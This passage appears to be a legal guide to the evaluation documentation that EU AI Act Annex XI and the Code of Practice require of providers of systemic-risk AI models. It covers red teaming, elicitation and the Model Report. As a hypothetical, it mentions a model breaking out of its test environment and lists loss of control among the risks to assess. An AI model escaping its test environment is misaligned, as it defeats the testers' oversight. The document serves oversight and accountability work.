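# Evaluation documentation for systemic-risk AI models under Annex XI of the EU AI Act

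## Who must hold the documentation and who can ask for it

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. Most of the Act covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as recruitment tools. Chapter V covers the models underneath those products and puts the heaviest duties on companies whose models are among the most capable. These companies must test their models for large-scale dangers and keep a technical file that covers the tests. Annex XI lists the file's minimum contents. Its Section 2 applies only to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk ("systemic-risk models") and covers evaluations, adversarial testing and system architecture.

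### Which models, and which companies

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and companies can build it into many different systems. The large language models behind chat assistants are the usual case, and a recital quoted in the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives large generative models as a typical example. The definition applies whether a company sells access to the model over the internet, builds it into its own product or offers the parameters for download. It has one exception, for models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The exception appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

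A systemic risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", can spread at scale across the value chain, and has a significant impact on the Union market. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard therefore rises as the best models improve, and a company would struggle to apply it to a model still in training.

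Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities when the total computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as 3.7 × 0.2. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about twelve days at full speed to reach that total, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

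A provider whose model exceeds the threshold of 10^25 FLOPs must notify the Commission within two weeks, and it may argue in the notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, Article 52 also provides that the Commission publishes a list of systemic-risk models and that a provider can contest the classification. Summaries such as compliance-ai-h.pages.dev's *EU AI Act* give only "more than 10^25 FLOPs" and omit the rebuttal and the designation.

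The duties fall on the provider, which is the company, person or public body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. They apply whether or not the provider charges for the model, and wherever it is based. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the Union for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. This includes building the model into one's own product. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it also includes internal use if the internal process is essential for a product or service offered to third parties or affects the rights of people in the Union. A developer that keeps its strongest model in-house should therefore check how it uses the model before assuming that the research exception applies.

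These duties mostly don't apply to companies that adapt someone else's model. The Commission says in the same FAQ that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) makes a company a provider only in exceptional cases.

Under Article 54, a provider from outside the Union needs an authorised representative inside it. The representative must verify that the provider has drawn up the Annex XI documentation and keep its own copy available to the authorities for ten years after the model reaches the market.

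### The duty to test and the duty to write it down

Article 55(1)(a), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires providers of systemic-risk models to perform model evaluation using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks.

An *evaluation* is a structured test in which someone gives the model tasks under stated conditions and scores the results. It may measure a capability, such as whether the model can find a flaw in software, or a tendency, such as whether the model misleads a user when that would help it finish a task.

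A *benchmark* is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule, which allows comparison between models and over time. Because the tasks are fixed, they can appear in a model's training data, and the model can then score well without having the skill being tested.

*Elicitation* is the technical work of getting a model to show its full capability in a test. Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 security problems when the tester allows one attempt and no tools. The tester then adds a tool for running code, allows ten attempts and improves the instructions, and the model solves 55. Both scores are accurate, but someone who wants to know what a determined attacker could do with the model needs the second. A reader who sees only the first cannot tell whether the model is weak or the tester put too little effort into elicitation.

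*Red teaming* is an exercise in which people, sometimes with the help of other models, act as attackers and look for ways to make a model or its safeguards fail. They adapt their attacks to what works instead of following a fixed list of questions. Red teaming is one form of adversarial testing, the broader term in Article 55 for deliberate attempts to cause such failures. A red team reports the failures it finds. If it finds none, the safeguards may be strong, or the team may have had too little time and expertise.

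The duty to document is in a different article, Article 53(1)(a), and applies more widely, to providers of general-purpose models. A provider must "draw up and keep up-to-date" the technical documentation of its model (European Commission, *Article 53*, consolidated text of 27 July 2026). The documentation includes the training and testing process and the evaluation results, and Annex XI sets its minimum content. A provider that writes the documentation at release but doesn't update it as the model changes is in breach.

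Section 1 of Annex XI applies to every provider with this duty. Prighter's *Annex XI* lists the section's first items, which include the tasks the model is meant to perform, the acceptable use policies, the release date, the architecture and the number of parameters. Providers give this information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". Section 2 applies only to providers of systemic-risk models, who must also document evaluation, adversarial testing and architecture.

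Testing and documentation are separate duties, and a provider could meet either one while failing the other. For example, a complete and honest account of poor tests would probably satisfy Article 53, even though the testing fell short of Article 55. Someone judging the file therefore has to assess separately whether the required entries are there and whether the testing they describe was good.

### Who sees the file

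The provider keeps the documentation and, under Article 53(1)(a), hands it over on request to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, or to the national competent authorities of the member states. Only the Commission supervises general-purpose AI models, and a recital to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, restates this exclusive competence. The Commission makes formal requests, carries out inspections and imposes fines under separate provisions.

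The public and the provider's customers have no right to the file. Authorities that obtain it must follow the confidentiality rules of Article 78, which also cover any trade secrets in it. Outside researchers therefore depend on what the provider chooses to publish. A published report on a model's safety tests is a separate document from the Annex XI file, even if much of their content is the same.

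No authority approves the documentation before a model is released, and Chapter V does not require a third-party conformity assessment for models. Some high-risk AI systems do need one before they reach the market, and the Omnibus makes the AI Office responsible for that assessment where it supervises the system. A provider can release a systemic-risk model without any official having read its Section 2 documentation, so its presence on the market does not show that the documentation is adequate.

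Companies that build products on a model receive a different, less detailed document. Article 53(1)(b) entitles them to enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well and to meet their own duties under the Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which start with a general description of the model and include no counterpart to Section 2 of Annex XI. The provider may also protect its trade secrets when preparing this information. A downstream company that asks for "the technical documentation" will normally get the Annex XII package, and should not expect it to record how the provider tested for systemic risk.

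| Document | Providers who owe it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Annex XI, Section 1 | Providers of general-purpose AI models, with an open-source exception | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Annex XI, Section 2 | Providers of systemic-risk models | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Annex XII information | Providers of general-purpose AI models, with an open-source exception | Companies that intend to build the model into their systems |
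| Summary of training content | All providers of general-purpose AI models | The public |

The open-source exception in the table comes from Article 53(2). It frees a provider from the Annex XI and Annex XII duties if the licence allows anyone to use, modify and distribute the model and if the provider publishes the weights (the numbers that training produces), the architecture and the information on usage. The exception does not apply to systemic-risk models, so a developer that releases such a model for free download must keep the same documentation as one that sells access to it. A practical reason for this, whether or not the legislators had it in mind, is that others can run their own tests on published weights but can't learn from them what the provider tested before release or what it found.

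### The Code of Practice

Annex XI is short, and the Commission's Code of Practice of July 2025 is more detailed. Providers can sign this voluntary code and then use it to demonstrate compliance. Article 53(4) allows this for the documentation duty, and Article 55(2), reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, allows it for the extra duties on systemic-risk models.

The Code's Transparency chapter covers Section 1 of Annex XI and all of Annex XII (European Commission, 2025), while Measure 10.1 of its Safety and Security chapter covers Section 2 of Annex XI. A signatory that has completed only the transparency paperwork has therefore not yet written anything for Section 2. Signatories also send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report for each systemic-risk model, a separate document with its own required contents.

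Signing a code has limited legal effect. A signatory can rely on the code to argue to the Commission that it complies, but the Commission may still be unconvinced. A recital to the Omnibus confirms that codes give no presumption of conformity, which would mean that the authority starts by assuming the provider complies. European harmonised standards do create that presumption, to the extent that they cover the duties in question, and providers can rely on a code only until a standard is published.

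A provider that does not sign the Code has the same duties under the Act, including those in Section 2. Unless it complies with a harmonised standard, it must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. In practice it has to explain its method as well as its results, because it cannot rely on the Code, which the Commission judged adequate in August 2025. It can still use the Code's structure.

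### Dates, and what the Digital Omnibus changed

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025; artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* cites Article 113(b) for the date. The Commission could not fine model providers for a breach until its enforcement powers over them began on 2 August 2026. Under Article 111(3), a provider that placed its model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply, so in October 2026 the documentation for such a model may still lawfully be incomplete.

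The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the enforcement powers began. None of its 43 amending points to the AI Act changes Articles 51 to 55 or Annexes XI to XIII. The Omnibus postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but does not change the dates for models.

Three passages in the Omnibus could be misread as changing the rules on Annex XI documentation. One adds a paragraph to Article 53 of Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, which concerns civil aviation, not to Article 53 of the AI Act. Another allows smaller companies to file simplified technical documentation, which the European Commission listed among the benefits for small mid-caps (companies that have just outgrown the small-business category). This applies to the Annex IV file for high-risk AI systems, not to Annex XI. The new Articles 75a to 75d, which give the AI Office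 detailed powers to investigate and impose penalties, also concern AI systems.

The only amendment within Chapter V affects the Code. The old Article 56(6) allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it general validity across the Union. The new version removes that power, and the Commission instead assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its assessment. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to an "approved" code, which no longer fits well. The recital resolves most of this difficulty by stating that providers should be able to rely on codes assessed as adequate. It cites Article 54(2), apparently by mistake, since the parallel clause for systemic-risk models is in Article 55(2).

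Article 53(6) lets the Commission amend Annexes XI and XII by delegated act, without a new law, in light of technological developments. An amendment takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. The Omnibus restates this power, which runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes. The current consolidated annex is therefore a safer basis for the documentation than a template made in 2025.

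## What the annex asks for, phrase by phrase

Section 2 of Annex XI has three numbered items. They total just under a hundred words in the English text that the Council of the European Union published in 2024, and the annex defines none of its terms. Two providers could therefore produce files of very different depth and both claim to have followed the wording.

Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the words mean. The European Commission acknowledges this in its FAQ and adds that its own guidelines on general-purpose models are not binding, although it will base its enforcement on them. The Court normally looks at a provision's wording, context and purpose. To read a provision purposively is to choose, among the meanings its words allow, the one that best serves its aim. Annex XI's aim is fairly clear. Providers write the documentation so that authorities can obtain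 it, and Article 53(5), in the Commission's consolidated text, gives "comparable and verifiable documentation" as the goal of any measurement rules made under it. This favours wide readings, because nobody can verify a score reported without supporting detail.

The prospect of fines favours narrow readings, because a provider can fairly object to being fined for leaving out an entry that isn't on the list. Wide readings are therefore safer when drafting the file, but anyone deciding whether a provider has broken the law should start from the narrow ones.

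### "Detailed description"

All three items in Section 2 require a "detailed description". The first point of Section 1 requires a "general description" of the model, and the second requires a "detailed description" of the model's elements and development. Annex XII, which covers the information for downstream companies, requires only "a description" of those elements. A Section 2 entry should therefore give more detail than a general description, and probably more than anything the provider's customers receive.

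It is less clear how much more detail the annex requires. On a narrow reading, an entry needs only enough detail for an official to follow what the provider did, while a wide reading requires enough for a competent outsider to check the work or repeat it. The rules on high-risk AI systems offer some support for the narrow reading. Article 11(1), as now worded in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), requires documentation to give authorities, "in a clear and comprehensive form", what they need to assess compliance. However, Article 53 has no such sentence for models.

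Section 1 applies "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". Section 2 has no opening sentence and no such qualification, and the layout of the annex suggests that the qualification covers only Section 1. A provider could argue that it also covers Section 2, because Section 2 adds to the list in Section 1. That argument would gain the provider little, since a systemic-risk model has a high risk profile by definition.

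### Item 1: evaluation strategies and results

The table shows what a provider could write under the narrowest and the widest reasonable reading of each phrase in item 1.

| Phrase | Narrowest entry | Widest entry |
|---|---|---|
| "evaluation strategies" | The risk areas and the kinds of test | For each evaluation, its purpose, set-up and timing, and the reasons for choosing it |
| "including evaluation results" | One headline score for each evaluation | Every result under every set-up, including tests that the provider abandoned |
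| "available public evaluation protocols and tools" | The names of the public benchmarks | The version of each benchmark and any departure from its published protocol |
| "other evaluation methodologies" | A statement that the provider also ran internal tests | An account of each internal test as full as a published protocol, and why no public test would do |
| "evaluation criteria" | What counts as a correct answer | Also the result at which the provider would treat the model as dangerous |
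| "metrics" | "Success rate" | The formula, the number of tasks and attempts, and the margin of error |
| "identification of limitations" | How the provider looked for weaknesses in the model | Also how it looked for weaknesses in its tests |

The gap is especially large for "metrics". Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a security task on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is then 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. A provider could truthfully enter either 20% or 89% as the "success rate", and the narrow entry doesn't show whether the figure is for one attempt or ten.

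"Evaluation criteria" could mean the rule for marking an answer or a pass mark for the model. A metric already includes the marking rule, so if each term in the list has a distinct meaning, "criteria" should mean something more. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because legislation often lists near-synonyms together.

Item 1 does not specify whether the provider must look for limitations of the model or of the tests. Article 53(1)(b) refers to the "capabilities and limitations of the general-purpose AI model", which suggests the model. But item 1 makes the search for limitations part of an evaluation strategy, where one would also expect the weaknesses of the tests. The Swedish version, the European Union's *Europaparlamentets och rådets förordning (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), is ambiguous in the same way. A careful provider would cover both. Item 1 requires the method for finding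 limitations and does not separately require the limitations found, though these would normally appear among the results.

The words "or otherwise", between public protocols and other methods, may give the provider a free choice or may mean that public protocols come first. The Swedish "eller annars" is close to "or else" and slightly favours the second reading. Under that reading, a provider would have to explain why it didn't use a public test. This is often easy to explain for dangerous capabilities, since developers can train on public questions and some questions are unsafe to publish.

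The testing itself must also meet the state-of-the-art standard in Article 55. A public benchmark can be years out of date, and the best test for a given risk may be private. A provider that runs only well-known public benchmarks could therefore satisfy item 1 and still fail to meet Article 55's standard.

Unlike the rest of Section 2, the second sentence of item 1 provides that evaluation strategies "shall include" criteria, metrics and a method for finding limitations. On its face, it governs the strategies themselves as well as their documentation. On this wide reading, a provider that never set any criteria is in breach, and better documentation cannot fix that, whereas on a narrow reading the provider can simply report that it set none. The wide reading seems preferable because "shall include" is ordinary legal language for a requirement.

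### Item 2: adversarial testing and model adaptations

Item 2 seems to be missing a word. It requires the provider to describe the "measures put in place" for adversarial testing, then lists "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning" after a comma, with no "and". Alignment here means training that brings a model's behaviour into line with what its developer intends. The sentence could require a description of the adaptations themselves, or only of measures connected with them. All language versions of EU law are equally authentic, so comparing them sometimes resolves such doubts, but the Swedish version has the same comma. It also translates "alignment" as "harmonisering", the word it uses for harmonising laws, so it doesn't clarify the technical meaning.

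On the narrowest reading, the provider describes only adaptations made for testing, such as a copy of the model trained not to refuse requests so that testers could see what the model was able to do. On the widest reading, the provider describes every change it made after the main training run and the effect of each. The widest reading is more natural, because alignment and fine-tuning are ordinary stages of development and few people would call them measures for testing. It also adds less work for the provider than it might seem to, because Section 1 already requires it to describe the training methods and main design choices.

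The words "measures put in place" raise a more serious difficulty, because they cover the arrangements for testing and not the findings. Under the narrowest reading, a complete entry might read, "Eight employees attacked the model for two weeks, and an outside firm attacked it for one week." The provider would not have to say whether anyone succeeded. Under a broad reading, the entry would also give the scope of the exercise, the testers' access, the methods they tried and the failures they found.

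The "evaluation results" in item 1 probably include the results of adversarial testing, because Article 55(1)(a) requires model evaluation "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". Article 53(1)(a) supports this reading, since it also requires the results of the model's evaluation and treats Annex XI as a minimum.

The annex covers adversarial testing in item 2, separately from evaluation. A reader judging a red-teaming exercise needs to know who attacked the model and how, which matters much less for a fixed benchmark, and item 2 supplies that information. This is a simpler explanation for the separate items than an intention to let providers leave out the findings. A provider that wanted to omit them could reply that the annex mentions results only for evaluation, and that criteria and metrics suit a scored test better than an open-ended search for failures. Even if the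 provider were right about the annex, Article 55 would still oblige it to document its adversarial testing somewhere.

Item 2 begins with "where applicable", but every provider of a systemic-risk model should have adversarial testing to describe, because Article 55 requires it. A provider that answered "not applicable" would be admitting that it had broken that article. The qualification can still matter for the rest of the item, for instance where a company releases a model without any alignment or fine-tuning, or where no outsider took part in the tests.

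With "internal and/or external", the annex itself lets the provider choose internal testers, external testers or both. An entry that describes only internal tests is complete on the narrow reading, but on the wide reading it should also state that nobody outside the company tested the model, since the reader would otherwise have to guess whether anyone had.

### Item 3: system architecture

Section 1 already requires "the architecture and number of parameters" of the model. If item 3 is to add anything, "system architecture" must cover more than the model. On the narrowest such reading, it covers the software the provider runs around the model, such as a filter that screens requests, a tool that lets the model run code, and a second filter that screens the answers. The provider could satisfy this reading with a diagram and a paragraph on each component.

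Taken literally, the phrase could also cover every customer's product that contains the model. No provider could describe thousands of products it has never seen, so the widest reasonable reading covers the provider's own products and whatever it knows about its customers' products. The word "system" should not be given too much weight, however, because the Swedish Section 1 begins with a description of the general-purpose AI *system* where the English has *model*. This suggests that the people who prepared the annex did not always keep the two apart.

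The description must explain how components "build or feed into each other". The European Union's Swedish text is clearer, with a phrase that means "build on or influence each other". This supports an entry that covers how components affect each other as well as how data flows between them. For example, if the first filter blocks a request, the model never receives it, and a looser filter would make the same model seem more dangerous.

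"Where applicable" matters more in item 3 than in item 2, because Article 55 does not oblige a provider to build a system. A company that only publishes a model's weights for download could write "not applicable" on the narrow reading, but on the wide reading it would still have something to describe, since it must have run the model inside some software to test it. Safeguards such as filters outside the model are not model adaptations, so a provider that leaves item 3 empty may not have described them anywhere in its Section 2 documentation.

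### What the text does not mention

Section 2 does not mention several things a specialist would look for in a test report. For each, the table gives the nearest wording in the Act and whether a purposive reading could cover it.

| Not mentioned | Nearest wording | Could a purposive reading supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | "metrics"; "number of data points" in Section 1 | Yes |
| Uncertainty | "metrics"; "identification of limitations" | Probably |
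| Elicitation effort | "evaluation strategies"; "state of the art" in Article 55 | Probably for tools and attempts, doubtful for hours and money |
| Model version | Documentation "of the model", which the provider must keep up to date | Yes |
| Tester independence | "internal and/or external" | Only whether the testers came from inside or outside |
| Raw outputs | None | No |
| Pass marks | "evaluation criteria" | Probably, if the provider set any |

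The case for reporting sample size is strong. A model that solves 3 tasks out of 5 and one that solves 300 out of 500 both score 60%. If the tasks are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval is about 56% to 64% for the larger test and about 15% to 95% for the smaller one. An official who sees only "60%" can't compare or verify the result. Section 1 also requires information on testing data, including the number of data points, where applicable. The Act defines testing data, for AI systems at least, as data for an independent evaluation before release, which describes most safety tests well. A provider could object that Section 1 means the data set aside during development and not tests for dangerous capabilities.

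The same reasoning applies to the margin of error, though slightly less securely, because a reader can often estimate a rough margin from the number of tasks, and a provider could argue that reporting the count is enough. That estimate is too small when the tasks are similar to one another or when a human grader scores them.

Section 2 does not ask for the model version, which gives a provider some textual basis for leaving it out. Annex IV, the list for high-risk systems, requires "the version of the system reflecting its relation to previous versions", and Annex XII requires the versions of relevant software, so the legislators evidently knew how to ask for one. But a provider may test one version of a model and release another some weeks later. If the file does not identify the version used in each test, the reader cannot tell whether the results apply to the model on the market, and the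 file is hardly documentation "of the model".

The annex's wording partly covers elicitation effort. A description of an evaluation strategy is not detailed if it omits the tools and the number of attempts, since those choices can change a score severalfold. The wording less clearly covers how many hours the testers spent trying to improve the score, although a reader would want to know.

Even a purposive reading cannot extend Section 2 to raw outputs or tester independence. Raw outputs, such as transcripts of the model's attempts, are data and not a "description", however detailed. An outside firm is still "external" even if it depends on the provider for most of its income. The Commission can ask for material on either point through a request for information, but it cannot treat its absence from the file as a breach of Section 2.

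### Measure 10.1 of the Code

Signatories of the Code of Practice also work from Measure 10.1 of its Safety and Security chapter, which lists four descriptions. These do not correspond neatly to the annex's three items.

The model's architecture comes first. Section 2 doesn't require this, but Section 1 does, so a signatory can use the same material for both.

The next line covers how the model is integrated into AI systems, "insofar as the Signatory is aware". It corresponds to item 3 but replaces "where applicable" with a limit based on what the signatory knows. This change favours the wide reading of "system architecture", because the limit would be pointless if the description covered only the signatory's own software. On its face, though, the measure does not oblige a signatory to find out how customers use its model, so a signatory that makes few enquiries will have little to report.

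The third description covers the evaluations, including their results and strategies. Measure 10.1 does not repeat the annex's requirements for criteria, metrics and a method for finding limitations, but a signatory should still include them because a voluntary code cannot remove requirements from a regulation. The measure also has no separate line for adversarial testing, so a signatory has to document its red teaming under evaluations. Because the measure expressly includes results with evaluations, it is hard to argue under the Code that the red-teaming findings can be left out of the file.

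The last description covers safety mitigations, while the annex refers to "model adaptations". These only partly overlap. A filter that blocks dangerous requests is a mitigation, but it doesn't change the model. Fine-tuning can adapt a model for reasons unrelated to safety, such as making it better at accounting. A signatory that follows only Measure 10.1 could leave such fine-tuning out of its documentation, even though the annex covers it on the wide reading.

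Measure 10.1 also goes beyond the annex by requiring signatories to keep records of the processes, measures and key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation, and of their justifications for the methods they chose. An annex entry can be complete without explaining why the provider preferred one test to another. The justifications can provide that explanation, but they are harder to write convincingly later if nobody kept notes.

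Signatories to the Code must keep the documentation available for at least ten years after the model reaches the market. Neither Annex XI nor Article 53 sets a retention period, and the ten-year rule for authorised representatives affects only providers from outside the Union. A provider based in the Union that has not signed the Code must therefore draw up the documentation and keep it current, but no express rule sets how long it must be kept.

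Updating creates a related problem, since a provider could overwrite the results for an early version with those for a later one. For the Section 1 form, the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) commits signatories to keeping earlier versions of their documentation until ten years after the model's release and to protecting the records from unintended alteration. A signatory would be wise to treat its Section 2 documentation the same way, because the results that matter most after an accident may be those from before the last update.

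The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records that xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show compliance with the transparency duties by other means. The Code places Section 2 under Measure 10.1 of that chapter, so xAI can apparently rely on the Code for its Section 2 documentation but not for Section 1, even though both duties come from Article 53(1)(a).

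### How the Commission could change the wording

When the Commission amends Annex XI by delegated act, it must do so "in light of evolving technological developments". It could easily justify a new entry on elicitation, since models now use tools and work through long tasks that older tests did not allow for. A requirement for independent testers would be harder to justify, because the reasons for it have more to do with incentives than technology. The Commission could argue that testing has become so specialised that providers can no longer check their own work adequately. EU law also confines delegated acts to the non-essential elements of a law, so an amendment could add detail to the documentation duty but could not turn it into a licensing scheme.

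Article 53(5) separately empowers the Commission to set "measurement and calculation methodologies" for Annex XI. It refers "in particular" to points 2(d) and (e) of Section 1, on computing resources and energy, which leaves room for other entries. The Commission might use this power to standardise how providers calculate success rates or margins of error, without amending the list. On a stricter reading, the power covers only quantities that the annex already requires, and a margin of error is not clearly one of them.

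The amended Article 97, as reproduced by RGPD, requires the Commission to report on both powers at least nine months before their first five-year term ends, or by about the start of November 2028.

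## What the Code of Practice's Model Report adds

A company that signs the Code of Practice has to write more about its tests than Annex XI requires, and it sends much of this to the AI Office without being asked. It does so mainly through the Safety and Security Model Report ("Model Report"). *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out what this report must contain in Commitment 7 of the Safety and Security chapter. A signatory's evidence on its evaluations is therefore spread over three documents.

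| Document | Content | Recipient | Timing | Permitted redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 2 documentation (Measure 10.1) | Detailed descriptions of architecture, integration into systems, evaluations and safety mitigations | AI Office and, under the Act, national authorities | On request | Measure 10.1 mentions none |
| Model Report (Measures 7.1 to 7.7) | Reasons for accepting the risk, test results with samples, mitigations, near-term plans | AI Office | By release, with a possible delay of up to 15 business days | Only what national security laws require |
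| Public summary (Measure 10.2) | High-level account of the risk assessment results and the mitigations | The public | No deadline, and only if necessary | Details that would weaken mitigations, and sensitive commercial information |

A signatory can reuse text between the Model Report and the documentation required by Measure 10.1, but neither contains everything in the other, so someone judging the testing needs both. The Model Report needs only a high-level description of the architecture, while Measure 10.1 requires a detailed one. Measure 10.1 also covers every evaluation under the safety chapter, including the quick automated checks that signatories run at set points during development. The Model Report covers only results "relevant to understanding the systemic risks".

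They also need the company's Safety and Security Framework, which defines the levels of risk the company will accept. Signatories give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it internally.

### The case for releasing the model

Under Measure 7.1, the signatory describes how it developed the model, what the model can do, how the model tends to behave, and which tools and access it has. The signatory also describes the versions on the market and how their risks and mitigations differ.

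The same measure requires a specification of how the model should behave. The specification covers the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, the topics it should refuse, and the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before a conversation begins). An official can then tell whether a surprising answer in a test was a failure or what the company intended.

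Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification, with reference to the Framework's risk tiers, of why the systemic risks are acceptable. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. For these risks, the tiers must be measurable, be based on capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not reached. The signatory also adds a safety margin to allow for later improvements in the model, weak elicitation and safeguards that attackers get around. The Code doesn't fix the size of the margin.

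Suppose a company sets its highest cyber tier at 50% of a set of network-intrusion tasks, and its testers get the model to 30%. The company allows a margin of 15 points, so it treats 35% as its limit. A new tool that raised the score to 36% would undermine the company's justification for accepting the risk, even though the model would still be well below the 50% tier. Someone who sees only the 30% score cannot tell how close the model is to the company's limit.

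The signatory must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. In the example, one such condition would be a score above 35% with any publicly available tool. The AI Office could later check whether that had happened, which would be hard with a vaguer condition such as "a significant increase in capability". The report must also explain how the signatory decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

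CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies choose their own tolerance for risk, but argues that defining it in advance stops them from adjusting it before a release. The Code gives weaker protection, because Measure 1.3 allows a signatory to update its Framework. The signatory must explain each change in a changelog, but no rule freezes the tiers while it tests a model. An official should therefore compare the date of the current tiers with the date of the first test results.

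### Results, samples and testers

Measure 7.3 covers the evidence behind the justification. The signatory explains how it identified the risks, how each could lead to harm, and how probable and severe it considers the harm. It compares the risk after mitigation to the risk from the fully elicited model. It also describes its safety and security mitigations, the limitations of the safety mitigations, and its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

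Point (1)(e) requires "all results" of evaluations that are relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and five kinds of information about them:

- how the signatory conducted the evaluations;
- the tests and tasks they involved;
- how it scored them;
- how it elicited the model's capabilities;
- how the scores compare with human baselines, across model versions and across evaluation settings.

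The Model Report requirements settle several doubts about the annex's wording. For example, signatories must compare scores across settings, so they cannot report only the score their model reached without tools. A human baseline also helps readers interpret a score. Solving 55 of 100 security problems is more alarming if experienced professionals solve 40 of them than if students solve 90. However, signatories need to compare with humans only "where applicable", and a company that never measured human performance might claim that the comparison doesn't apply.

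The word "relevant" leaves a larger gap, because the signatory is the first to judge what is relevant. A signatory could leave out a test that it abandoned halfway as uninformative, even if the early results were worrying. The chapter's recitals favour a broad reading of the word, since they require signatories to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Listing abandoned tests, with a sentence on why each one was stopped, is therefore safer than omitting them.

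Under point (1)(f), the report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For a long task, a sample may be a trajectory, the full record of the steps the model took. Samples let an official see whether the model failed because it lacked the skill, it refused, or a tool crashed. All three count as failures in the score, but only the first is evidence that the model is incapable.

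Five samples reveal only common faults. If a software error spoiled half the runs in a large test, the chance that at least one of five random samples would show it is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. If the error spoiled 5% of the runs, the chance would fall to 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, and the AI Office would need 59 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further random samples, and it should probably do so for any evaluation on which the justification depends.

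The signatory draws the samples itself, and the Code doesn't require it to show that the draw was random. It can make the randomness easy to check by recording the total number of runs and how it selected the samples, such as the seed of the random number generator. It must also provide any trajectories that materially inform the understanding of a risk. For example, a run in which the model broke out of its test environment would belong in the report even if it wasn't in the random sample.

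Point (1)(g) covers the access and other resources that the testers had. A team that spent three days with a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may well report no dangerous capability, and so may a team that spent six weeks with a version that never refuses. The second finding is much stronger evidence, and the AI Office can use the information under this point to tell them apart. Independent external evaluators may send details of their own access directly to the AI Office, and Measure 7.4 requires the signatory to provide any available reports by those evaluators.

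### When the report is due

Under Measure 7.7, signatories must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time they place the model on the market. They can send a link or use a secure channel that the AI Office specifies. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) offers a guide to submitting these documents.

A signatory may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must then provide an interim report without delay, containing the information in Measures 7.2 and 7.5. Measure 7.2 covers the company's argument for releasing the model. Measure 7.5 covers developments that could change systemic risk more broadly, such as a new training technique or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. The interim report need not include the evidence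 from Measure 7.3, so a model could be on sale for up to 15 business days before the AI Office receives any test results.

Measure 7.6 requires the signatory to update the report after release whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been materially undermined. Such grounds include further training, access to new tools, a serious incident, and better evaluation methods that cast doubt on the earlier tests. The signatory has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish the update, with no fixed limit. If it deliberately changes the model in a way that triggers an update, it must repeat the full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. Once it has approved an update internally, it has five business days to give the AI Office access to the updated report.

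Signatories also update the report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. They can skip this update in any of three cases:

- the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report;
- the signatory will release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk that the signatory has identified.

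The first exception is limited because outsiders can make an unchanged model more dangerous. If someone publishes a harness that doubles the model's score on cyber tasks, the signatory may have to update the report under the general rule, regardless of when it last did so.

### Reductions for small firms and for safer models

Small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps may give less detail in the Model Report, "to the extent necessary" to reflect their size and capacity. They may shorten entries but have no general permission to omit them. A ten-person team could describe its elicitation in one page where a large company would need twenty, but it would still have to provide five samples per relevant evaluation. Larger signatories can cite the recital on proportionality, under which the level of detail should match the systemic risk, but this does little to help a company with a very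 capable model.

The "similarly safe or safer model" route in Appendix 2 is available to companies of any size. The signatory compares its new model with a safe reference model, one risk at a time. The new model qualifies if three conditions hold:

- the signatory foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm;
- the new model scores no higher, within a negligible margin of error, on any of the relevant lightweight benchmarks;
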